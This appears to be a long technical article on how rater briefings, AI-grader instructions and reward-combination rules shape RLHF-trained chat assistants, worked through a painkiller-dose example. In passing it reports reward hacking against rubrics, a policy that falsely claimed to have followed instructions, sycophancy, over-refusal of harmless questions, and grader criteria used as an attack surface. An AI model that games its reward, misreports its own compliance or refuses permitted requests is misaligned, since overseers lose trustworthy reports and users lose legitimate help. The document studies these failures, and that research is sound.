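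Each group of ten people then judged a total of 500 pairs on a different map, without feedback. A control group of ten learned the game but no rule. The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule in this experiment and three related ones, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | Matched accumulated reward | Matched regret |
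|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant numbers beside each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the rule, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the same game, the accumulated-reward and regret groups followed their rules about equally often after training, although the regret group agreed with its rule more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average agreement was 6.3, compared with 4.2 for the accumulated-reward group. A trainer could therefore probably get a safety pool to choose Y in the painkiller case even if many of its members would rather give the dose. Judging by the pay, the whole session took only about half an hour.

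There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The trained groups' question also named the rule they had been taught, so the effect isn't due to the training alone. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the accumulated-reward group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group for failing checks of attention and understanding, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training. The statistical tests also treated each person's 50 choices as independent evidence, a problem that the design effect corrects in surveys.

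### From choices to rewards and behaviour

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested what behaviour each group's choices would produce. They fitted a reward function to each group's choices, assuming the group had followed its rule. A reward function gives points to things such as moves, coins and the destination. They then calculated the best way to play for those points and checked how well it scored in the real game. The regret group's choices led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's.

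Choices from the accumulated-reward group matched the rule well but led to comparatively poor play, probably because of the pairs the group judged. If both paths have three moves, adding 10 points to every move raises both scores by 30 and changes nobody's preference, so the labels can't show whether moving loses points or earns them. If the learned reward gives points for moving, the van can keep earning them without ever arriving. Pairs in which one path reaches the destination early help to show whether moves should earn or lose points, but the dataset had too few of them. Play improved when the researchers added 50 artificial pairs of this kind.

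When the setting changed, only the accumulated-reward rule carried over. New groups of ten learned a rule with the van and then judged paths in a spaceship game with different scenery and points. The regret group matched its rule no more often than the control group did. Its members found it harder to concentrate and felt less sure of their calculations than the accumulated-reward group, so the researchers suspect fatigue. People with no training also made the choice the regret rule recommends 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The regret group's choices still produced near-optimal play more often than the control group's did, but with ten people per group, this result may be partly luck.

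The difference between the two rules matters little for most chatbot training, because raters usually judge a single finished response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference mostly disappears when there is only one step to judge. It could return when raters judge long conversations or the work of AI agents, where a response may look good now but leave the user worse off later.

### Changing only the question

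The simplest version of the game experiment changed only the question, without teaching participants a rule. Nine people per group judged the same paths. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards accumulated reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no measurable effect on how often people's choices followed regret. Even so, the reward functions learned from both of these groups led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's.

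Questions can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. They asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. Instead, the choices shifted significantly towards regret, which was a different rule in this version. A developer who rewrites a safety pool's question to make it clearer could also change the standard its raters apply without noticing.

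*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) traced how a change in the form of the question affects the output of language models. It compares ratings, where judges score each response separately, with rankings, where they compare two. The researchers collected both kinds of feedback from people and AI graders and trained reward models on them. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Judges favoured the system built from the same kind of feedback they were asked to give. The classifiers in the hate-speech experiment had no such advantage on labels collected with the layout they were trained on, so different ways of asking don't always affect the learned model in the same way.

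### One AI grader, different instructions

AI graders make these experiments easier because a researcher can change the instructions and keep the grader. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one grader, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to score responses under six prompts. The researchers turned each set of scores into preference pairs and trained a smaller model on each set with direct preference optimisation. Before this training, the smaller model averaged 34.03 out of 100 on a group of standard tests. With the simplest prompt, which asked the grader to score one response at a time, the average rose to 43.45. With the most elaborate prompt, it rose to 40.33, a gain about a third smaller.

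Less than half of that difference came from the written guidelines. Showing the grader two responses together instead of one lowered the average score by 1.98 points. Adding general guidelines to the two-response prompt lowered it by another 0.17, while asking for explanations instead added 0.28. Detailed guidelines that a language model wrote for each task lowered the score by 0.90 compared with general ones. He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work better because they leave more to the grader's judgement. That may be true of general quality, but an average over tests of mathematics, coding and conversation can't show whether a particular rule took effect. A guideline about medicines, for example, could completely change what a model tells users about painkillers without changing the average.

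*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment at Anthropic in which Kundu and colleagues trained models under either a detailed constitution or a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The general principle worked surprisingly well, but specific principles gave the researchers more control over the behaviour each one described. The safety briefing in the painkiller case had no such specific principle.

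Studies from 2026 show that policies trained on different rubrics can behave quite differently. *RubricArmor* (2026) compared rubrics that several systems wrote for the same 2,000 user requests, training three policies on each set. All the rubrics improved the policies. One of the three policies won more comparisons when trained on a rival system's rubrics than on RubricArmor's. The order reversed after adjusting for length and style, so some of the rival's advantage evidently came from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

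*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares several policies on the same 541 requests with precise instructions. One policy ended 133 of its responses with a summary or an assessment of its own work, and 56 of those endings claimed that it had followed the instructions. The model it was trained from ended 10 responses this way and made that claim once. The same policy broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters, while a policy trained on a different rubric reward broke 34% and almost never praised itself. The reward systems differed in more than the wording of their rubrics, so the wording may not have caused these differences.

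Rubric training can also make a model worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on ordinary rubrics cut a small model's score on a set of consensus criteria for health answers from 54.1 to 26.0, and a larger model's from 62.5 to 29.5. Policies trained on a different kind of rubric did better by 4 to 20 points, depending on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The gap was smallest under the strongest penalty tested, as the formula for the ideal policy would suggest, but it was largest at a moderate penalty rather than at zero.

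The order in which instructions change may also matter. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised a rubric during training as the policy's mistakes changed. Retraining from the start with only the final version recovered 5.0% of the original gain in one test and 20.7% in another. Briefings for human raters also change during the work, so two pools that end with the same guidelines could have supplied different training data if one received an important correction weeks earlier.

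Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on changed instructions. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, they found that changing an AI grader's written criteria can change its labels and, through them, the behaviour of the trained policy.

But a change of instructions doesn't always change the labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by keeping the responses the same and reversing the meaning of the grading criterion. A grader that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The grader did so in 16.8% of cases with responses from Google's Gemma and 32.2% with responses from Meta's Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but the researchers checked them by hand, and such errors are unlikely to explain so many failures. The grader may have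 relied on its own idea of a good answer, much as survey respondents skip a definition they think they already know.

Graders can also respond to wording that shouldn't matter. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that reordering or paraphrasing a rubric without changing its criteria shifted scores noticeably for some grading methods and much less for others. Two pools of AI graders could therefore disagree because one rubric paraphrases the other, or agree even though their rubrics conflict.

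### One set of instructions, different AI graders

AI graders given the same document can still read it differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models to judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.42.

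Whether Claude or o3 was stricter depended on the question. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude faulted it for leaving those topics out. On a question about bank loans, o3 faulted the response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it as educational. The researchers had written their questions to force a choice between two values, so everyday questions would probably cause less disagreement.

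The researchers compared five existing OpenAI models that were supposed to follow the same spec, rather than training new ones. All five broke the spec in 0.7% of cases where they gave similar answers, and in 9.7% of cases where they differed most. The researchers think unclear or conflicting rules had given the models inconsistent training. This is plausible, but the models also differed in size and training data, and some questions are hard however clear the rules are.

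*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of changing the grader by training the same small model five times, each time with a different AI grader but the same rubric. The resulting policies differed from each other about as much as a trained policy differed from the untrained model. No grader was best at everything. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the grader, 97% of the policy's responses hit a limit of roughly 4,000 characters.

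By contrast, *QUBRIC* (2026) found that replacing the grader with a smaller one left the quality of the trained policy essentially unchanged. The researchers had rewritten their questions so that rubrics could check the answers more reliably, which may have left the graders less to interpret. If so, clear criteria would protect a developer against differences between graders, but nobody has tested this by comparing clear and less clear rubrics with the same set of graders.

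Different readings of the same text can reverse the sign of a reward. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), three AI graders (Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) chose between responses under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers then fitted a reward to each grader's choices. Gemma's reward favoured sycophancy, Qwen's was nearly neutral, and GPT-OSS's penalised it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that an ambiguous criterion makes a grader a source of noise, and the three fitted rewards suggest that a grader can also introduce a stable bias.

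A rubric's effect may change during training even when nobody edits the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift. As the policy changes, the grader applies the same words to new kinds of response, and the policy may learn to meet the literal wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose. Some systems also update the grader during training.

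Different documents can also explain the same labels about equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes two language models that each inferred a list of principles from the same set of human preferences. One list was mostly about empathy and relationships, the other about practical advice and managing the conversation. An AI judge given these lists as instructions predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of new labels correctly. The judge may have been right about different pairs with each list, but the result suggests that two briefings may not conflict just because they read differently.

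### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured how differently briefed rater pools affect a trained chat assistant. Researchers would have to assign raters to briefings at random, train a separate language reward model on each pool's labels, combine the scores and measure the policy trained on them. Existing experiments each omit at least one of these steps.

| Experiment | What differed | Furthest result | Link left untested |
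|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Layout of the task | Classifiers' predictions | From a briefing to preferences, and from rewards to a policy |
| Parmar and colleagues | Examples in the instructions | Questions that people wrote | From the changed instructions to a model trained on the results |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Rule or question | Play in a grid world | From briefings to language models, and from separate rewards to a combined one |
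| *Peering Through Preferences* | Ratings or rankings | Responses picked by reward models | From conflicting briefings to a policy trained on combined rewards |
| He and colleagues | AI grader's prompt | Trained language model | From human raters to separate reward models and a combined score |
| *Judging the Judges* | AI grader | Trained language model | From different instructions to different policies |
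| Ding and colleagues | AI grader's criteria | Trained language model | From human pools to a combined reward |

A test of the painkiller case would need two safety pools, one briefed with a line about medicines and one without it. Raters in both would judge the same pairs, and researchers would combine each pool's reward model with the same helpfulness model under the same rule. Comparing the two resulting policies on questions about medicines would measure the effect of the missing line, and comparing them on other subjects would show whether the effect spread. A third safety pool, with the same briefing as one of the others, would show how much the policies differ by chance, which the hate-speech experiment couldn't show. Nobody has run this test, and one likely reason is that researchers would have to buy the same safety labels three times.

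## How separately trained reward models conflict when combined

No one has yet tested how leaving a line out of a briefing affects a chat assistant, but part of the effect can be calculated. The Bradley–Terry model determines what each reward model learns from its pool's labels, and the combination rule determines what happens when two reward models disagree. On the painkiller question, a developer can reverse the policy's answer by training the safety pool more thoroughly, without changing the raters, the briefing or the weights.

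### What a margin measures

The level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, but the size of the differences between them depends on how consistently the pool chose. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that has an extra term for the rater:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × (q(X) − q(Y))))

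Here q(X) and q(Y) are the true qualities of the two responses, and t ranges from 0 for a rater who guesses to 1 for a fully committed one. An ordinary reward model has no separate term for t, so it learns a margin equal to t times the true difference and can't separate the two factors using the labels. Suppose X is better than Y by 2 units. Fully committed raters choose X 88% of the time, which gives a margin of 2. Raters with a t of 0.5 choose X 73% of the time, which gives a margin of 1, even though they think just as highly of X.

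Liu, Cai and colleagues studied how to pay raters for effort, but training can also make raters more consistent. In the earlier example of two well-trained pools, raters went from following their pool's standard 80% of the time to 95%. That would more than double the margin on any one pair, from 1.39 to 2.94.

A wide margin doesn't show that raters cared much about the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example much like the following. Half of one group thinks Y is better than X by 3 points, and the other half thinks it is worse by 1, so Y is better on average. Half of a second group thinks Y is better by 1 point, and the other half thinks it is worse by 3, so X is better on average. Both groups split evenly, so a reward model would learn a margin of zero from either, and no method that uses only the choices can always recover which response is better on average.

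The developer's decisions also affect the scale of a reward model's scores. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) treated the scale as arbitrary and regularly adjusted the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread, because the game-playing agents they trained were very sensitive to the size of the rewards. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open language models, describes training a reward model to leave a wider gap between two scores when raters had called one response "significantly better". Under that method, a vendor whose raters give stronger verdicts, as Scale AI's did for HelpSteer3, would probably produce wider gaps even if its raters chose the same responses as other vendors' raters.

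### Drilling one pool

Suppose 90% of the helpfulness pool still chooses X, but the safety pool is a little less cautious than before, and only 70% of it chooses Y. The developer adds the two reward models' scores with equal weights. A trainer then gives the safety pool more training on its existing briefing, which still doesn't mention medicines. Through practice and feedback, the raters learn to choose the more cautious option whenever they are in doubt, and 95% of them now choose Y.

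| | Before the drill | After the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pool choosing X | 90% | 90% |
| Safety pool choosing Y | 70% | 95% |
| Helpfulness margin for X | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| Safety margin for X | −0.85 | −2.94 |
| Sum (from unrounded margins) | +1.35 | −0.75 |
| Policy's chance of giving X | 94% | 18% |

The last row assumes that the starting model was equally likely to write either response and that the penalty strength b is 0.5. Nobody's values have changed; the only change is that the raters who used to side with the developer have learned to apply their briefing the way their trainer does.

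Adding reward margins is the same as multiplying odds. Before the drill, the helpfulness pool favours X by 9 to 1 and the safety pool favours Y by 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 27 to 7 for X. After the drill, the safety pool favours Y by 19 to 1, and the combined odds become 19 to 9 for Y. With equal weights, the combined reward always favours the choice of the more unanimous pool, so the policy's preference switches to Y once more than 90% of the safety pool chooses Y. Multiplying odds works well for independent evidence about a single question, but these pools answer different questions, and the safety pool is nearly unanimous because of its trainer's drill.

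Removing the last few dissenters widens the margin most. Moving the safety pool from 70% to 80% for Y widens its margin by 0.54, while moving it from 95% to 99% widens it by 1.65. Real reward models won't match these figures exactly, but more consistent labels should still widen the margin. A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training would see little change from the drill, because the vote already removes the dissenters.

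The developer could give X the higher combined score by cutting the safety model's weight below about 0.75, but the same weight applies to every prompt. Suppose a user asks how to disable a neighbour's burglar alarm. Again, 90% of helpfulness raters prefer the response that explains how, and 95% of safety raters prefer the one that declines. This time the developer agrees with the safety pool. The margins are the same as on the painkiller question, so a weighted sum favours the informative response on both questions or on neither, and no choice of weights gives the developer's preferred result on both.

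### Rescaling the scores

Developers know that unequal scales cause problems. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on training image generators, notes that the reward with the widest spread dominates a plain sum and makes the weights very hard to tune. Developers usually standardise each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does this within each batch of training data before adding two bonus rewards, each with a weight of 0.1. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same for three kinds of reward.

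Whether standardising the scores helps with the painkiller depends on how far the drill's effects spread. Suppose both models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 across a batch. Before the drill, the standardised margins add up to 0.67 in favour of X. If the drill made the safety pool more consistent on every subject, and all its margins grew 3.5 times, the standard deviation would also grow 3.5 times. Dividing by it would cancel the change, so X would keep its lead.

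If the drill changed only choices about medicines, and medicines make up a small part of the batch, the standard deviation would stay close to 2 and the standardised sum would favour Y by 0.37. A gap in a briefing mostly affects the subject it leaves out. The developer most needs standardising to work on that subject, but standardising over a whole batch is least useful there.

A newer method standardises each reward among several responses to the same prompt. *GDPO* (2026) introduced it because standardising only the total can give identical training signals to responses with quite different combinations of rewards. *C-MORAL* (2026), a system for designing molecules, writes the calculation out:

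standardised score = (score − average for this prompt) / (standard deviation for this prompt + a tiny constant)

This does remove a difference in scale confined to medicines. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the painkiller question, two like X and two like Y. The helpfulness model's standardised scores are +1 for X and −1 for Y, and the safety model's are the reverse. The two scores add up to zero for every response, whether 51% or 99% of the safety pool chose Y.

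The drill no longer matters, but neither does the strength of the helpfulness pool's preference. A pool that is almost indifferent counts as much as one that is nearly unanimous. Even slightly more weight on helpfulness would favour the informative response on both the painkiller and the burglar alarm. Real groups of responses vary more than this, so the margins still have some influence. The method can work well when each reward is sound. *Arena-T2I Hard* found that the method improved an image generator on two rewards at once, while training on either reward alone made the other worse.

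### Switches, limits and minimums

Uniform harshness cancels out in a weighted sum, but some other combination rules compare a score with a fixed threshold or with another model's score, so the level of the scores matters too. To compare the rules, suppose the helpfulness model scores X at 1.2 and Y at −1.0. The safety model scores Y at 1.0, and the drill lowers its score for X from 0.15 to −1.94. These scores have the same margins as before.

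| Combination rule | Favoured before the drill | Favoured after the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | X by 1.35 | Y by 0.75 |
| Safety score only, for prompts marked as risky | Y by 0.85 | Y by 2.94 |
| Helpfulness score, unless the safety score is too low | X by 2.20 | Y by 0.94 |
| Limit on average harm | X, if the multiplier is below 2.6 | X, if the multiplier is below 0.75 |
| Lower of the two scores | X by 1.15 | Y by 0.94 |

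Meta combined the second and third rules for *Llama 2*. It collected comparisons for helpfulness and for safety under separate guidelines, and it instructed safety raters, among other things, to concentrate on adversarial prompts. It trained a reward model on each set. During the policy's training, a response received its safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score.

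On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness pool's ratings don't affect the reward, so whoever decides that questions about medicines get a tag also decides that Y wins on the painkiller question. On an untagged prompt, a difference in briefing matters only if it pushes a response below the threshold. The drill lowers X's score from about 0.54 to 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is just below the threshold.

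The policy's training then compares the safety model's score for X with the helpfulness model's score for Y, although the two scales have no common zero point. If the helpfulness model had scored every response 2 points lower, which would fit its labels equally well, X would have received the higher score despite falling below the threshold. Meta standardised the scores only after choosing which model's score to use for each response, so standardising couldn't put the two models on a common scale.

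Meta chose the threshold by checking it against its own safety comparisons. About 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. Like a test against gold labels, this check would not have revealed any gap in the safety guidelines.

Meta's two reward models learned somewhat different standards. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the raters' choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta suggests that a single model would have difficulty with the tension between the two aims. The prompts differed as well as the guidelines, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the briefing. Meta also trained each model on some of the other's data. A tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, which made it more accurate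 when both responses were safe. Such mixing might also reduce the effect of a gap like the one about medicines.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* still uses a switch, in which the prompt determines which rewards apply, and adds a veto against responses that exploit flaws in the rewards.

### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They used the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a "cost model", which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

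The safe and unsafe labels give the cost model a meaningful zero. Training pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if raters had compared every response with an imaginary one exactly on the borderline. The policy then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. At each moment it trains on a weighted sum:

reward = helpfulness score − multiplier × cost

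The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

If the cost limit is zero, this method automatically corrects for a uniform difference in scale. If the safety pool became more consistent on every subject and all costs tripled as a result, the multiplier would settle at a third of its previous value and the policy would not change. But if the pool labeled more responses unsafe, the zero point of the cost scale would shift, which would tighten the limit on every subject.

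The multiplier is also a single number that depends on all the prompts in training. If the policy is already safe on other subjects, the multiplier stays low and the model keeps giving painkiller doses. If the policy keeps giving harmful answers about weapons, the multiplier rises and the model may stop giving painkiller doses. A developer could accidentally cause this by adding a batch of prompts about weapons.

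The limit applies to the average cost, so low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others. If the painkiller question were the only prompt, the policy would give X about 34% of the time after the drill, the largest share that keeps the average cost at zero.

Dai and colleagues compared their method, an adjustable multiplier, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved results on one aim but worsened them on the other, and even moderate weights gave smaller improvements than the multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters also agreed more often when asked about the criteria separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This is good evidence for asking two questions, but the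 same workers answered both, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two pools have inconsistent briefings.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this method doesn't guarantee the trained model will stay within the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Stronger guarantees would not help in the painkiller example, because the costs still come from labels. A policy could stay within the limit with near certainty and still refuse to state a dose that the developer considers safe.

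### Taking the lower score

A developer who wants every response to satisfy both pools might use the lower of the two scores. Taking the lower score is sensible when several models measure the same thing on the same scale, but the two pools' scores have no common zero. If the safety scores were all 5 points higher, the helpfulness score would be the lower one for both X and Y, and X would win even after the drill.

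Multiplying scores is a gentler way to penalise a response that does badly on one of them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks lists of items, rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 among the candidates for one request, raises very low scores to a small minimum, and then takes a weighted geometric mean. If the minimum is 0.01 and the weights are equal, response X, with 1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety, gets a combined score of 0.1, and so does response Y, with the reverse.

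A third response that states the dose but mostly urges the user to see a pharmacist might get 0.5 from each model and 0.5 overall. A plain average would rate all three responses about equally, but multiplication favours compromises. This is useful if both pools are partly right. In the painkiller case, it would teach the policy to pad a good answer because one pool's briefing left out medicines.

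### Giving more weight to consistent ratings

A developer might want to give more weight to more reliable scores. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this without further training. They had a language model rate responses from about 70,000 pairs against ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

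Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that human raters had preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Li and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight that falls as its entropy rises:

weight of a rule ∝ exp(−entropy / 2)

This raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. With a different starting model, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%.

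The same formula could backfire with rater pools. Suppose the helpfulness pool's ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale, while the drilled safety pool gives half its responses the lowest rating and half the highest. The helpfulness ratings have an entropy of 1.61 and the safety ratings 0.69, so the formula would give the safety pool 61% of the weight and the helpfulness pool 39%. The drilled pool already has wider margins, and this would increase its influence further. The formula does not distinguish a pool that is confident because it is right from one that is confident because of its training. Applying it to rater pools is an extrapolation, since Li and colleagues tested rules with one AI grader at a time.

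Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that training would give a rule with maximum entropy almost no weight. The theorem assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher, but a rule could spread its ratings perfectly evenly and still always rate the better response higher. The case for the method therefore rests on the correlations, which come from only ten rules.

Training on safety data can make a reward model too cautious about questions that only sound dangerous. One of their comparison models, a single Bradley–Terry reward model, was trained on the same safety data without separate rules. It ranked the right response higher in 99.3% of cases where a model should refuse, but in only 13.6% of cases where a question sounds dangerous and a model should answer. Their weighted rules raised accuracy on these questions to 72.4%. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller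 could easily be one of them.

### Errors that averaging keeps

Developers sometimes average several reward models or AI judges so that their mistakes cancel out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's standardised score into the response's true quality, an offset for the prompt and an error that depends on the response. Standardising scores over all prompts doesn't remove an offset, such as extra severity on medical questions, but comparing two answers to the same question does. The safety pool's preference for Y is an error that depends on the response, so it remains in that comparison.

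Averaging the judges' scores reduces such errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. The survey researchers' design effect applies again here: if the errors of five judges have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 1.67 independent judges. If a developer trained five reward models on the safety pool's labels, all five would probably learn to prefer Y. Averaging their scores would keep the error, and their close agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

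Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting an error shared by all the judges requires evidence about quality beyond the judges' scores. They also show that shared errors matter more in training than in ordinary grading, because a policy that tries many responses is more likely to find one that the judges overrate. Their upper bound on the average overrating grows slowly with the number of responses tried, rising by about 73% between 10 and 1,000 responses.

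Shin and Sala (2026) identify the same limit in *VoirDire* and suggest a way around it. Judges may agree because they all like long or well-formatted answers. To test this, Shin and Sala edit an answer in ways that shouldn't change its quality, such as adding formatting or removing repetition, and measure how the judges' scores change. They then give less weight to whatever changed. On 12 datasets, this reduced errors by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points compared with existing methods, though one of those methods did slightly better on one dataset.

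The technique needs edits that don't change the true quality. Removing the dose from X would show how strongly doses affect the safety model's score. But the briefing left open whether they should affect it, and the developer has to decide that first.

### Merging the labels instead

The developer could avoid a combination rule by training one reward model on both pools' labels. If the helpfulness pool supplies 60% of the labels, raters prefer X in 66% of the merged comparisons before the drill and 56% after it. With b at 0.5, the policy's chance of giving X falls from 79% to 62%, a much smaller change than when the developer adds the scores of separate models.

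The results differ because merging averages percentages, which can't go above 100%, while separate models add margins, which have no upper limit. Even if every safety rater chose Y, X would still win 54% of the merged comparisons. With separate models, raising the share of safety raters who chose Y from 95% to 99% would move the sum of the margins from −0.75 to −2.40.

But each pool's share of the labels now acts as its weight, and a developer may have set that share without much thought, for example by using whatever labels each vendor delivered on time. If the safety pool supplied 60% of the labels, X would win 54% of comparisons before the drill and 39% after it.

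Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible responses, a reward model trained on merged labels ranks them by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its chance of beating another response chosen at random. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

Suppose some of the comparisons include R, a flat refusal that doesn't mention a pharmacist. The figures for the safety pool are from after the drill.

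| Comparison | Helpfulness pool | Safety pool | Merged labels (60:40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 90% | 5% | 56% |
| X beats R | 95% | 10% | 61% |
| Y beats R | 90% | 60% | 78% |

X wins 58.5% of its comparisons on average, and Y wins 61%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X wins when raters compare the two directly. Y's easy wins against the refusal raise its average. A developer could change the policy's answer just by adding refusals to the comparison data.

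Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested merged labels on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The helpfulness comparisons mostly contained ordinary requests, while the harmlessness ones mostly contained prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. At first, the merged reward model therefore learned to score responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness and responses to provocative ones by harmlessness. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. GPT-3.5's instructions were based on those Anthropic's raters had received. When it used the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

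They then tested three reward models on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the unsafe response about half the time. The one trained only on harmlessness labels did so less than 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The merged model preferred the unsafe response in about a quarter of cases and judged helpfulness almost as well as the helpfulness-only model. A conflict hidden in the labels can evidently lead a reward model to prefer unsafe responses. However, the experiment mixed two opposed criteria, and two briefings for the same criterion would usually conflict on far fewer pairs of responses.

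Developers often send different kinds of prompts to different pools, and a reward model trained on the merged labels can then learn to apply each pool's standard to the kind of prompt that pool rated. If most questions about medicines went to the safety pool, merging the labels would barely weaken that pool's preference for Y.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where the labels conflict. They then judge each response by the low end of its range. In one version, this cut the preference for unsafe responses from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The method doesn't require a record of which criterion each rater used, so it could also help, they note, when raters interpret their instructions differently. But it penalises a response for being controversial, regardless of which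 raters are right. A response could lose points over a dispute that one more line in the safety briefing would have settled.

Merging also favours whichever group supplies the most labels. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies a reward model trained on raters who have different goals but all want to avoid the same dangers. Lin and Brown prove that such a model learns the shared aversion if that aversion is strong enough, and that once one group's share of the labels passes a threshold, the model ranks everything exactly as that group does. With ten possible behaviours, any share above 90% is enough. A share of 65% is enough if, in the larger group's ranking, at least four other behaviours lie between every pair that the groups disagree about.

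In one of their simulated tasks, most raters wanted an agent to stay still and a minority wanted it to run, while everyone wanted it to avoid certain areas. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority. The reward model learned to discourage entering the forbidden areas, but it also rewarded staying still too much. When the researchers added its scores to the reward for a new task, the agent's performance depended heavily on the weight given to those scores and suffered from the imbalance in the data. Something similar could happen within a single safety pool if one vendor supplies most of the labels and interprets the briefing differently from the others.

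## How conflicting rewards show in a model's behaviour

Users of a chat assistant see its answers but not the labels or briefings behind them. When two pools' rewards conflict, training can push the model towards one pool's answer, a compromise, or something neither pool judged. AI companies have described models that refused harmless questions or flattered their users, and in one case the developer partly traced the fault to its instructions to raters.

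### How the conflict can come out

If the policy can write only X or Y, it favours the one supported by the larger weighted margin. With the drilled safety pool and b at 0.1, a safety weight of 0.70 would produce X about 80% of the time, while a weight of 0.80 would produce it 17% of the time. A small adjustment to the weights could therefore make a new version state doses far less often. The conflict would show as an abrupt change between versions on one subject, however the user phrases the question.

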